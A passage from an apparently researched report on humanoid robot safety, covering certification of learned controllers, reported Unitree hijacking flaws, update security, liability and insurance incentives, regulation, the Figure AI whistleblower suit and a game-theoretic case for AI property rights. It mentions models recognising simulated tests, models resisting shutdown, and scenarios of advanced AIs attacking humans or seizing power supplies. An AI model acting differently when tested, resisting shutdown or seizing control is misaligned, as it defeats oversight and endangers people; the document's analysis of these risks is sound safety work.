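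One reason for caution is that models can misjudge timing. In the ASIMOV videos, models had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong performer on this task, was off by 0.75 s on average. A robot walking at 1.5 m/s covers 1.1 m in that time.

Reliability is even harder to achieve. If people approach a robot ten times an hour, a detector that must meet the limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for a typical PL d function may miss only one approach in about 23 million. A camera takes many pictures of each approach, so an error in one picture may not matter, but a person hidden behind a pallet will be missing from all of them.

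### Nvidia's Halos and what the certificates cover

Nvidia (2026) announced Halos for Robotics in June as a complete safety system, with a computer, an operating system, sensor connections and software for monitoring people. Agility, the first humanoid maker to use parts of it, uses them to detect people around its Digit robot.

One software safeguard uses cameras in the building instead of on the robot. Nvidia gives the example of a driverless forklift that loads trailers. AI software finds and follows people in the pictures, and a second program combines the views and discards outdated reports. A third program determines whether the forklift should stop, slow down or carry on. This program runs on a "safety island", a processor isolated from the main computer, with its own power, clock and connections. Monitoring software raises an alert if a camera is blocked or the light changes so much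 that the AI may no longer be reliable.

The forklift's own sensors often mistake the trailer walls for obstacles, so the system switches off the onboard protection while the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras show nobody in the loading area. This speeds up the work, but if the cameras miss a person, the onboard sensors stay off. Those sensors would still be on if the cameras were used only to add extra stops. The monitor for blocked cameras helps only with problems it can recognise, and the AI may also miss someone in a clear picture.

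Nvidia's product page, *Robotics Safety*, calls the operating system "safety-certified". The announcement and the technical description are more specific:

| Part | Status in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Thor chip and Halos Core, the base of the operating system | TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has inspected them under the car safety standard ISO 26262; Nvidia says Halos Core holds automotive certification |
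| Computer, operating system and sensor connection for robots | TÜV Rheinland, another testing company, is inspecting their "certification readiness" |
| Safety island | Nvidia describes it as "SIL 3 capable" |
| Forklift example | TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept; the software is in early access |
| Detection of people by Digit | In development, with independent certification still to come |

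"Capable" means that a builder could use the processor in a system of that level, which is roughly equivalent to PL e, but using it does not give the finished robot that rating. Nvidia owns the inspection laboratory that helps customers prepare for certification, although the US accreditation body ANAB has accredited it, and outside companies issue the final certificates. Halos may save robot makers a lot of work, but by June no humanoid had received a safety certificate through it.

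### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

The first obstacle is that dangerous situations are rare. To show with 95 percent confidence that a controller meets the same PL d limit, engineers would need about 6.8 million hours of operation without a single dangerous failure. A thousand robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would need about 1.7 years to reach that total. The hours count only if the work resembles what the robots will do in future and the software stays the same, so a maker with a fleet of this size that updates its controller every month would never reach it.

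Simulation allows more hours of testing. However, Alt and colleagues expect models to learn to recognise simulated tests, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to a real kitchen.

Engineers also lack a complete description of what counts as safe. A light curtain only has to stop the robot when something interrupts a beam, but nobody can write down every safe and unsafe action in a kitchen with a child in it. Better benchmarks cover more cases but don't remove this problem. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes Google's newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is unsure. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, calls the test necessary but insufficient because it doesn't certify a complete system or establish what a particular robot may do at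 a particular site.

Adding a second AI model as a guard helps less than it might seem, because both models can fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two detectors misses one person in 1,000. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss one person in a million. If 10 percent of the mistakes have a common cause, such as dark clothes in poor light, both would miss about one person in 10,000, a hundred times as many.

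A dirty lens affects every program that uses the camera, and a crash of the main computer stops both the controller and its safeguard. Two models trained on the same pictures may fail to recognize the same things, even if they run on separate computers. Text on a poster could also mislead both models.

### A simple computer that supervises a complex one

Engineers can address part of this problem by leaving the complex controller uncertified and adding a simple safety computer, with its own sensors and power supply, that can override it. For example, the safety computer might stop the robot if it moves faster than 0.3 m/s while the laser scanner detects anything within 2 m. Engineers can test every branch of such a short program, and the rule stays the same when the maker changes the controller.

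The supervisor can enforce only what it can measure. It can limit speed and keep the robot out of a room, but it cannot tell a sponge from a knife without the kind of AI that nobody can yet certify. It also needs a safe action to command, and for a legged robot that action still depends on the balancing software.

A simple safety computer limits the worst physical harm with a reliability that engineers can calculate. The robot's AI reduces harms that no simple rule covers, but engineers should not count on it when deciding how close people may come. Some AI safety researchers study models that resist being shut down, which is another reason to keep the emergency stop outside the model's control, preferably by hardwiring it.

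A separate computer adds cost, weight and wiring, and is hard to install late. Friedrich (2026), in *AI can't outrun a humanoid's hardware*, argues that fault detection and safe states are easier to build in from the start. He works for a chip maker that would profit from this, but a buyer who has tried to fit a separate stop circuit into a finished robot would probably agree.

### Remote supervision by the maker

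A person in a control room can judge an unfamiliar situation better than a fixed rule can, provided the robot asks for help in time. But if each of 1,000 robots needs three minutes of help every hour, 50 people have to be on duty at all times. A power cut can also make many robots ask at once, as happened with Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

The robot also has to send data often enough for supervision to prevent accidents. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that a Unitree G1 reported its condition to servers in China every 300 seconds, without telling the user. Such reports can help detect a worn joint, but they are too infrequent to prevent accidents, since the example humanoid can walk 450 m between two of them. Prevention needs live video and a fast connection, which reduce the owner's privacy and give an intruder more to exploit.

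### What intruders could reach on Unitree robots

Security researchers have repeatedly found ways to take over Unitree's robots. In the first widely reported case, the Go1 robot dog contained an undisclosed remote-access channel that let outsiders view its camera, control its movement and reach other devices on the owner's network. ZME Science's *These robot dogs kept going viral on social media* reports that the researchers counted 1,919 robots that had used the channel, including some at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon.

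Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) calls the channel an apparent backdoor. According to TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called it a security vulnerability and said that hackers had illegally obtained a key to an outside company's cloud service. Either way, the robots' owners did not know about the channel and had not agreed to it. Unitree cancelled the access key two days after receiving the report. The researchers' advisory, *CVE-2025-2894*, still recommends disabling the robot's end of the channel because the danger could return.

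In September 2025 two researchers published a flaw that gave an attacker within Bluetooth range complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. They warned that an infected robot could automatically infect others nearby. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), they had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after publication, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon.

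Hijacking can also disable other safeguards. In a third case, from August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme took over a G1 robot remotely and said that an attacker could tamper with its perception and movement and switch off collision detection. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) notes that Laflamme tested the attack's spread between robots on only two machines, so nobody knows how far it would go in a warehouse.

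Unitree responded better this time. It fixed its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000, and he praised the company's cooperation. The fix closed the route that let a stranger take over any G1, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). But the flaws in the robot's own software remained, and as of the end of August nobody outside the company had confirmed a version that fixed them.

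Unitree is not necessarily the least secure maker. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on its robots because they are available and affordable. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers*, published by Modern Robotics & A.I. in December 2026, also described flaws in robot vacuum cleaners and a military-style robot dog. But *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey comparing six platforms, finds large differences between makers and links them partly to target prices and to how makers deliver updates. It says that Spot, Boston Dynamics' much more expensive robot dog, is widely regarded as a benchmark for security.

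### Updates that repair a fleet or compromise it

The G1 case shows the benefit of a central connection. When Unitree corrected its cloud service, it protected every G1 from that route at once, and owners did not have to install anything. A maker can also send out new software overnight if it finds that its robots fail to detect wheelchairs. Without a connection, a technician might have to visit every home and warehouse.

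The same connection lets one mistake or one intruder affect the whole fleet. On the G1, the program that manages updates also receives commands. An attacker who gained control of a maker's update system could send harmful software to 10,000 robots in one night. A refusal model or motion filter on the main computer would not protect against this, because the update could remove it.

A maker can reduce this risk by having each robot check a cryptographic signature before it installs anything and by keeping the signing key on a computer without an internet connection. In a fleet of 10,000, it can also send an update to 100 robots and wait a week before updating the rest, so that an accidental error initially reaches only 1 percent of them. Robots should install updates only while sitting or docked. The safety computer should either reject remote updates or accept them only after someone has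 pressed a button on the robot. Errors in its program then take longer to fix, which is acceptable if the program is short enough to test thoroughly.

Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to put Unitree robots on an isolated network and switch off Bluetooth. This keeps most intruders out, but if the network has no internet access, the robot can't download the maker's software fixes. A laboratory can install them by hand, but most families will probably leave the robot online and rely on the maker to keep its servers secure.

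## Liability, insurance and other economic incentives

A family that relies on the maker's servers needs the maker to have a reason to spend money on those servers. A maker that skimps on security saves money, while the people its robots injure bear the loss. Liability and insurance shift some of that loss to the company that made the robot or the business that runs it. They can influence a company's decision to pay for a separate stop circuit or another month of tests, but they can't stop a robot that is already swinging its arm at someone.

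Some proposals would create incentives for the machines themselves. They would give future AI systems with goals of their own the right to hold property, so that these systems would benefit from peace and stand to lose from violence. This could affect only machines that plan ahead. When a robot fails because its knee breaks, a fine can influence its maker but not the robot.

### When a maker pays for safety

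Product liability, which is mostly state law in the United States, requires companies to compensate people injured by their defective products. If a single robot leaves the factory with a cracked joint that injures someone, that person usually doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. If the claim is that the design itself is defective, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. The price of a missing safeguard can decide the case because it affects whether adding the safeguard would have been reasonable.

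Suppose a safety system costs $3,000 per robot and removes a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 that the robot causes a $5 million injury. Without the system, the expected loss is $2,500 a year, or $12,500 over five years. A maker who must pay for every injury in full therefore saves $9,500 per robot, on average, by installing it.

A maker that can pay only $500,000 can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is $250 a year, or $1,250 over five years, so it saves $1,750 by leaving out the safety system. The injury still costs $5 million, but the victim, the victim's family or a health insurer bears most of it. In this example, the maker needs at least $1.2 million at stake for the system to pay for itself.

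Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and Steven Shavell analysed the effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The problem gets worse as the company sells more robots. A fleet of 10,000 would cause 25 such injuries in five years, at a cost of $125 million, and equipping all of them would cost $30 million. But the first claim would use up everything the company has, so it can lose at most $50 per robot. A maker that expects large future profits has more to lose than its cash, because bankruptcy would end those profits too. The problem is therefore worst with small makers and importers that can close one company and open another.

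Even a rich maker may pay too little if victims rarely win. Someone hurt by a robot with a learned controller, for example, may find it hard to show what was wrong with the software. If one injured person in five receives compensation, the expected payment falls from $12,500 to $2,500, which is again less than the price of the safety system.

### What compulsory insurance changes

If the law requires the maker to carry $5 million of liability insurance, the insurer expects to pay out $2,500 a year for each robot without the safety system, so it has to charge at least that much plus its own costs. With the safety system, the premium for this risk falls to almost nothing. The small maker now faces nearly the same calculation as the rich one, so it installs the system.

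Compulsory insurance works only if the required cover is high enough. With $500,000 of cover, the same maker would pay $1,250 in premiums over five years and risk another $1,250 of its own money, which together are still less than the $3,000 cost of the system. The insurer must also check whether each robot has the system. If every maker pays the same premium, one that leaves the system out saves $3,000, and because insurance also protects its assets, it has less reason to install the system than it would without insurance.

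The risk of a new kind of robot is hard to price. At the assumed rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots would cause one injury every two years on average, with a 37 percent chance of none in a given two years. An insurer could watch such a fleet for a long time without learning whether it was twice as dangerous as the maker claimed. At first, the insurer would have to rely on engineering evidence, such as the calculated failure rate of the stop circuit.

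An insurer can also make a policy conditional on precautions, such as testing the emergency stop every month. But if the insurer refuses to pay because the owner broke a condition, an injured person may get no insurance money. Under compulsory car insurance in many countries, the insurer must pay the victim first and can then recover the money from the driver. Insurers normally exclude harm that the policyholder caused on purpose, so premiums have little influence on an owner who wants to hurt someone.

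Neither the EU nor the United States has a general requirement to insure robots. In 2020, the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the proposal did not become law.

### When the victim works next to the robot

Most strong robots are still used in factories and warehouses, where workers' compensation covers injuries. The employer or its insurer pays an injured worker's medical bills and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, US workers usually can't sue their employer, but they can still sue the company that made the machine. After the transfer vehicle killed Robert Williams at Ford's plant in Michigan, his estate sued the maker, Litton Industries, and in 1983 a jury awarded it $10 million.

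The employer decides whether to put up a fence and whether to train people in lockout, so its incentive matters as much as the maker's. Workers' compensation gives the employer a weaker incentive than full liability would, because the benefits leave out pain and much of the lost income. If the benefits for the $5 million injury come to $1 million, the expected cost over five years is $2,500, and the employer won't buy the $3,000 safety system to save that amount. US insurers raise premiums for employers with bad records, but a small workshop may go decades without a serious injury, so insurers can learn little about its fences from its record.

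Besides collecting premiums, Germany's statutory accident insurers inspect workplaces and publish safety guidance through their umbrella organisation, DGUV, so employers hear from them before anyone is hurt.

### European rules

A law that forbids the sale of robots without a safety system costs a maker with few assets $3,000 per robot, the same as a rich one. Requiring certification before sale therefore avoids the problem of limited assets, provided that inspectors can find uncertified robots. But regulators must know in advance what to require.

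Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the EU's machinery directive on 20 January 2027. A manufacturer must assess the machine's risks, document its design, declare that it meets the requirements and put the CE mark on it. Control systems must withstand foreseeable tampering, including over a network, and keep a record of changes to safety software. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine remotely.

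For most machines, the maker may carry out the assessment itself, but an independent body must do it if a safety function relies on self-evolving software that uses machine learning. A maker can avoid that expense by keeping machine learning out of the safety function. Engineers also recommend using a short, fixed program on a separate computer instead, so the cheaper design is probably also the safer one. The regulation excludes ordinary electrical household appliances, which other EU product laws cover, so the maker of a home humanoid must first work out which law applies.

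Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, the date by which EU countries must have it in national law. It removes several obstacles for people whom a robot has injured:

- Software counts as a product, and a maker is liable for defects caused by its updates or by the lack of a necessary security update.
- If a defect and a hijacker together cause an injury, the hijacker's part does not reduce what the maker owes the victim.
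- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.
- If the maker is outside the EU, the victim can claim from the importer or, failing that, from certain other companies in the supply chain.

These rules would raise the share of victims who recover compensation, which in the worked case can be enough to change the maker's decision. They don't require the maker to carry insurance. EU countries may set up funds for victims of insolvent companies, but if everyone contributes equally, such a fund compensates victims without giving a careless maker any reason to improve.

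The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and protection against attacks. Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape* (2026) expects many humanoids to count as high-risk, partly because they will be used in employment. But the Act's employment category mainly covers software that hires, assesses or manages workers, so a robot that only carries boxes may not fall under it. The duties were due to apply by August 2027, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026).

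Regulators can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for most breaches of these duties, even before anyone is hurt. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a maker with a turnover of €2 million can be fined at most €60,000.

### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no general requirement that robots get federal approval before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek recalls of dangerous consumer products, and OSHA can penalise employers for unsafe workplaces. Both agencies usually act after a robot is in use.

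Voluntary standards fall in between. ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the US version of the international standard for industrial robots, appeared on 29 October 2025. Robot Today also describes TR R15.108, a non-mandatory report on how to analyse the hazards of robots that can fall, as a stopgap until ISO 25785-1 is finished. A buyer or insurer can require compliance with a voluntary standard in a contract, and an injured person's lawyer can ask in court why the maker ignored it.

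China has chosen a framework specifically for humanoids. On 28 February 2026 its industry ministry presented the Humanoid Robot and Embodied AI Standard System, or HEIS. Robot Today reports that more than 120 institutions and companies worked on it, with notable participation from Unitree and AgiBot, in a market where over 140 makers had released more than 330 models. The system has six parts:

| Part of HEIS | What it covers |
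|---|---|
| Basic commonality | Shared terms and five grades of robot intelligence |
| Intelligent computing | AI models, training data, privacy and cybersecurity |
| Limbs and components | Motors, gears, hands and touch sensors |
| Complete machines | Balance, walking performance, power and reliability |
| Safety and ethics | Control-system safety, contact with people and priority for humans |
| Applications | Performance in factories, hazardous places, healthcare and homes |

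Robot Today contrasts the grade, which stays with the robot wherever it goes, with the American approach, which assesses a robot together with its task and workplace. A Chinese maker's grade would have no standing in the United States, and the company installing the robot there would have to assess the risks afresh. Grading the machine puts most of the work on the maker, while assessing the workplace puts it on the installer or employer.

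The American approach is more useful for restraining a strong robot, because a robot with a high grade for intelligence under the Chinese system can still stand too close to a toddler, and a buyer may take that grade as a sign of safety. The Chinese system covers the training of AI models, which the US robot standard leaves out. But it is a plan for many separate standards, and Chinese law distinguishes between mandatory standards and recommended ones. Where a standard is only recommended, safety depends more on product liability. China's Civil Code allows punitive damages if a company knowingly sells a defective product that kills or seriously injures someone.

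### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A well-funded company may still neglect safety if delay costs more than injuries. A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, makes a similar allegation. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, filed the complaint on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He accuses the company of firing him for his safety warnings. Figure denies this, and its spokesperson told CNBC that he was "terminated for poor performance" and that the company would discredit his "falsehoods" in court.

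Gruendel started as principal robotic safety engineer in October 2024, after more than 20 years in the field. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, he says he found no formal safety procedures and no system for reporting incidents or assessing risks. The only other person responsible for worker safety was an outside contractor with a background in chip manufacturing. Chief executive Brett Adcock and chief engineer Kyle Edelberg approved his safety plan but allegedly told him they disliked written product requirements.

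In July 2025 he measured the force of the Figure 02 robot's impacts. According to the complaint, it was twenty times the threshold of pain and, by his estimate, more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. The press accounts don't give the force in newtons or say which body part the pain threshold applies to, so readers can't check the two comparisons against each other. If he used the industrial limit of 130 N for the forehead, the force was 2,600 N. By the spring model, a hand with an effective mass of 4 kg would produce that force at about 4.6 m/s, so the claim is at least physically plausible for a fast arm.

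Gruendel also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep (6 mm) gash in its steel door. In another incident, a robot came within two feet of kicking a person in the head, according to Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post about the complaint.

Gruendel says he then tried to get an emergency stop for the robots that employees worked beside. According to Gizmodo, the company seemed to cooperate at first but later more or less abandoned the effort. Kalil adds that Figure dropped a certification for the emergency stop. Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports that in August, Gruendel discovered that someone had allegedly removed a safety feature because Edelberg disliked how it looked. By then, Adcock was meeting with Gruendel quarterly instead of weekly.

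The allegation most relevant to incentives is Gruendel's claim that he presented a detailed safety plan to investors, that it contributed to their decision to invest, and that Edelberg then cut it back. He warned that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent." Landymore places the cuts before the impact tests in July, whereas Ngo (2025), in *Engineer says he was fired*, links them to the close of the funding round in September, which valued Figure at $39 billion. The date matters because investors who learned of the cuts before they paid would have less reason to feel misled.

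Figure gave Gruendel a $10,000 raise in July and dismissed him on 2 September, citing a "change in business direction". He is asking for damages and a jury trial. The court does not appear to have ruled on his claims by early October 2026. A verdict in his favour might not establish how dangerous the robot was, since California law protects employees who had reasonable cause to believe they were reporting a violation.

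If he proved all of it, the case would show that investors can reward a safety plan without making sure that the company carries it out. They could have released the money in stages, each tied to a completed test. The case would also show that a company can have a financial reason to skip a safety test even under full liability, because delay is expensive. If investors expect a return of 10 percent a year, delaying a $39 billion company by one month costs them about $325 million, as much as 65 injuries at $5 million each. That overstates the cost of a single safety test, which would rarely hold up the entire business, but it suggests why managers might resist one. A regulator could take the decision away from them by barring the robot's release until the test is done.

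A test report showing that a robot can break a skull is useful to the company's engineers, but also to the lawyer of anyone the robot later injures, so a company that fears lawsuits may prefer not to run the test. In the EU, courts can presume that a product is defective if its maker withholds evidence. This gives companies less reason to hide a report, but no less reason to avoid writing one.

### Giving machines something to lose

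A robot that owns nothing is a more extreme case than the maker with $500,000, because no court can take anything from it. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that people should care less about whether future machines share their values and more about whether the machines obey the law. He compares this to choosing a foreign country to live in. A newcomer wants neighbours who trade on good terms and don't steal, whatever else they believe. When people no longer have useful skills to sell, they are like retirees in that country and mainly need others to respect their property.

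Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. The proposal covers AI that can do most human work, pursues goals that conflict with human ones and reasons about what people will do next. They consider today's systems too weak to need such an arrangement, because people can turn them off.

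They begin with a game between AIs and humans without any such rights. Each side can attack or leave the other alone. In each cell, the payoff for the AIs comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for the humans. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000, although each could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein argue that the legal background makes this outcome more likely, because an AI company owns its systems and has every reason to delete one with the wrong goals.

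In one version of the model, a right not to be deleted is enough to prevent a fight. The humans still exploit the AIs but treat them better, so the AIs get 1,500 for obeying, compared with 1,000 from a fight, and the humans get 3,500. This arrangement works only if the AIs get more than 1,000 and the humans get more than 3,000, which is what they would get by leaving the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both, because together they need more than 4,000. The AIs would also doubt the humans' promise, since keeping it would cost humans money every day.

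Trade between people and AIs makes both sides richer, so each has a reason to keep it going. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side gains 3 points per exchange, and the exchanges continue until one side attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has 5,001 points, more than it could have won by attacking at the start. A contract never to attack would not prevent war, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. Courts can enforce small contracts, and if an AI with savings commits fraud, a court can take those savings.

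The calculation is sensitive to discounting, the lower value that people put on gains further in the future. Salib and Goldstein ignore it and write that including it would in general only raise the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth more than 0.06 percent less than the one before, the total never reaches 5,000, however long the trade lasts. That limit is equivalent to a discount of about 20 percent a year with one exchange a day, but only 0.7 percent a year with one a month.

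Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that expects an attack still does better by fighting. If the trade is worth 5,001 in total, a 0.1 percent chance that the other side will attack is enough to make striking first the better choice. If it is worth 10,000, that chance has to exceed 83 percent. Peace therefore depends on very large gains from trade and on each side believing that the other recognizes them. Salib and Goldstein think law can help by giving both sides a shared expectation of how the other will behave.

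They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have seen less violence between the two groups, and Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 overview found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as the reverse. This supports the general idea, but none of these groups faced a neighbour that could do all its work better and faster.

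### Whether the strong need to trade

The main objection is that a party strong enough to take what it wants doesn't need to pay for it. Salib and Goldstein partly concede this. Their proposal is meant for AIs that would risk something in a fight, and they accept that a system able to overpower humanity reliably might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear. They also accept that trading existing resources protects people only until the AIs have bought what they want. After that, the protection continues only if human work is worth paying for.

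They point out that people are still better at handling untidy physical objects such as laundry. They don't expect this advantage to last, and capable humanoids would remove much of it. Their longer-term answer is comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes an hour.

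In the same way, an AI whose goal was to find as many prime numbers as possible might be short of computer chips. Any chip it used to steer a repair robot would be unavailable for finding primes, so it might instead pay people to maintain its servers, with medicines or anything else it could easily provide. This could remain true however intelligent the AI became, as long as chips stayed scarce and people didn't need them to live.

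Energy is the exception because people can't live without it. If energy is what limits the AI, hiring a person uses up the resource the AI values most. Salib and Goldstein write that its incentive would then be to seize the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark." They offer no assurance that chips will be scarcer than energy. The server job may also be a poor example, since steering one humanoid might take only a tiny part of a data centre's computing capacity.

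Comparative advantage explains why the lawyer hires the accountant instead of doing the work herself, but not why she pays the accountant instead of using force. She pays because force would be risky and illegal. An AI that could force people to maintain its servers would get the benefit of their work without paying for it.

Hanson replies that machines would need law among themselves. If the same courts and property rules covered both machines and humans, machines that robbed humans would put their own property at risk. This is a serious reply if there are many machines with competing interests, but a weak one if they act together. Even many separate owners can agree to exclude one group. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. The seizures continued even after others stopped lending to Portuguese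 traders and the country's commerce suffered.

In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could stay useful as trading partners for longer by building a system that would destroy resources AIs value if AIs ever took over. This shows how much the argument from trade depends on the threat of force. The argument works only if an AI expects to lose more by taking what it wants than by buying it, and a contract alone can't ensure that once the AI is stronger than the courts.

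## What cheap hardware leaves controllable

Robots may become too cheap and numerous for insurers and inspectors to track long before an AI is powerful enough to defy the courts. A company that installs a $100,000 robot arm usually has a safety officer, an insurer and a site that an inspector can visit, but someone who orders a humanoid online for the price of a used motorcycle may have none of these. Which controls still work will then depend on how cheap strong robots become and whether anyone between the parts factory and the buyer's home can still set limits on them.

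### Prices and numbers

In June 2026 Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 humanoid from 39,900 yuan to 29,900, or about $4,400, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026) lists a dual-arm version starting at 26,900 yuan, the K1 from Booster Robotics at 29,900 yuan, and the Bumi from Noetix Robotics at 9,998 yuan, about $1,470. Astribot's T1, an industrial robot, starts at 89,900 yuan, about $13,200.

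American makers charge more. 1X asked $20,000 for NEO when it opened orders in 2025. Elon Musk has said Tesla could build Optimus for less than $20,000 once it makes a million a year, but nobody has reached that volume, and the selling price would be higher than the production cost.

Buyers outside China also pay more for the same robot. VB.kg's *Китайский робот появился в продаже на AliExpress по цене от $815* reports that Unitree offered the R1 on the shopping site AliExpress for roughly $6,800 to $8,150, with free delivery to the United States. The $815 in the headline seems to be missing a zero. Private buyers could order it there as easily as universities could.

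Unitree's average humanoid price has fallen steeply, mostly because the company accepted a lower margin. According to its share prospectus, as quoted by ECNS, the average price fell 72 percent, from about 593,000 yuan in 2023 to 167,000 yuan in the first three quarters of 2025. Over the same period, the average production cost fell only 15 percent, from 73,200 to 62,200 yuan, and some of that may reflect a shift to smaller models. Unitree cannot cut its margin by that much again. The R1 sells for less than half of that average production cost, so Unitree must either build it far more cheaply or earn very little on it.

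Counts of humanoid robots vary. The research firm Omdia first put worldwide shipments in 2025 at about 13,000, including 4,200 from Unitree, according to Zhang (2026), in *Unitree unveils world's first mass-produced manned mecha from 3.9 million yuan*. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* later cited an Omdia figure of around 15,000, with more than 5,000 each from Unitree and AgiBot and a few hundred or fewer each from Tesla and Figure AI. Unitree itself claims more than 5,500.

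Output has grown quickly since. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026) reports Unitree's total production up to August 2026 and gives 6,500 for the whole of 2025. At most 11,500 robots were therefore made in the first seven and a half months of 2026, a rate of about 18,500 a year. If Unitree still has a third of the world market, that rate implies some 55,000 humanoids a year from all makers. Counterpoint Research estimates Unitree's share at just under a fifth, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out*, which would put the total above 90,000. ECNS relays a forecast of 100,000 to 200,000 from Chinese makers alone for 2026, but only the lower end looks achievable.

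Few of these robots do factory work yet. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have sold thousands to university researchers and other robot makers. Those buyers tend to know what a gantry is for, but later buyers may not.

### Humanoids built from ordinary parts

Someone who cannot buy a humanoid robot can build one. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) describes a robot that costs less than $5,000, with parts from ordinary online shops and a desktop 3D printer. *AGILOped* (2025) presents a $6,380 robot that moves 12 joints with ten ready-made motor units. The robot in *Arcadian* (2026) is 1.11 m tall and costs around $6,800. Its builder orders water-jet-cut metal plates for the places that carry the most load, prints the other structural parts and buys everything else, including the motors and circuit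 boards. The Arcadian team has published the drawings, the parts list and the software that trains and runs the robot, and users send back fixes that go into the next version. Builders do not need a manufacturer's approval to buy the parts, and a manufacturer cannot later withdraw the design.

These robots are weak. AGILOped weighs 14.5 kg and the Berkeley robot about 16 kg, so on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6 their feet slide when they push with 85 to 94 N. An adult can pick up either one. The Berkeley robot's plastic gearboxes are also weaker and less durable than metal ones. Its designers chose a cycloidal gear, in which a disc rolls around inside a ring and spreads the load over many teeth, and tested the printed gearboxes extensively. But a printed gear will soon fail under the 360 N·m of Unitree's strongest leg joint.

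The first robot to escape control is therefore likely to be small. It can't pin an adult to a wall, but it can hold a knife as well as a large robot can.

### Whether strong bodies will become cheap as well

Strong bodies may well stay expensive. A powerful, light joint needs strong magnets, hardened gears cut to within hundredths of a millimetre and a way to shed heat. Unitree develops and makes more than 90 percent of its core components itself, according to ECNS, so a competitor cannot simply order the same joint. Larger humanoids still cost much more than the R1. Leju Robotics sold its Kuavo models for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025, after a fall of nearly 26 percent. Unitree's GD01 is an extreme example, a walking machine that weighs about 500 kg with its pilot on board and punched through a brick wall in the company's video. It starts at 3.9 million yuan, according to Zhang, which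 is 130 times the price of an R1.

Car factories are a better guide than the GD01's price to what strong robots would cost in large numbers, because the GD01 is a novelty that few people will buy. Guo Tao, a consultant quoted by ECNS, says that existing suppliers to electric car makers can provide more than half of a humanoid's core components, including motors and gears. One such supplier, Shuanglin Group, is moving from the motors that slide car seats to planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push along a limb. Making the two products takes similar skills in cutting threads and gears.

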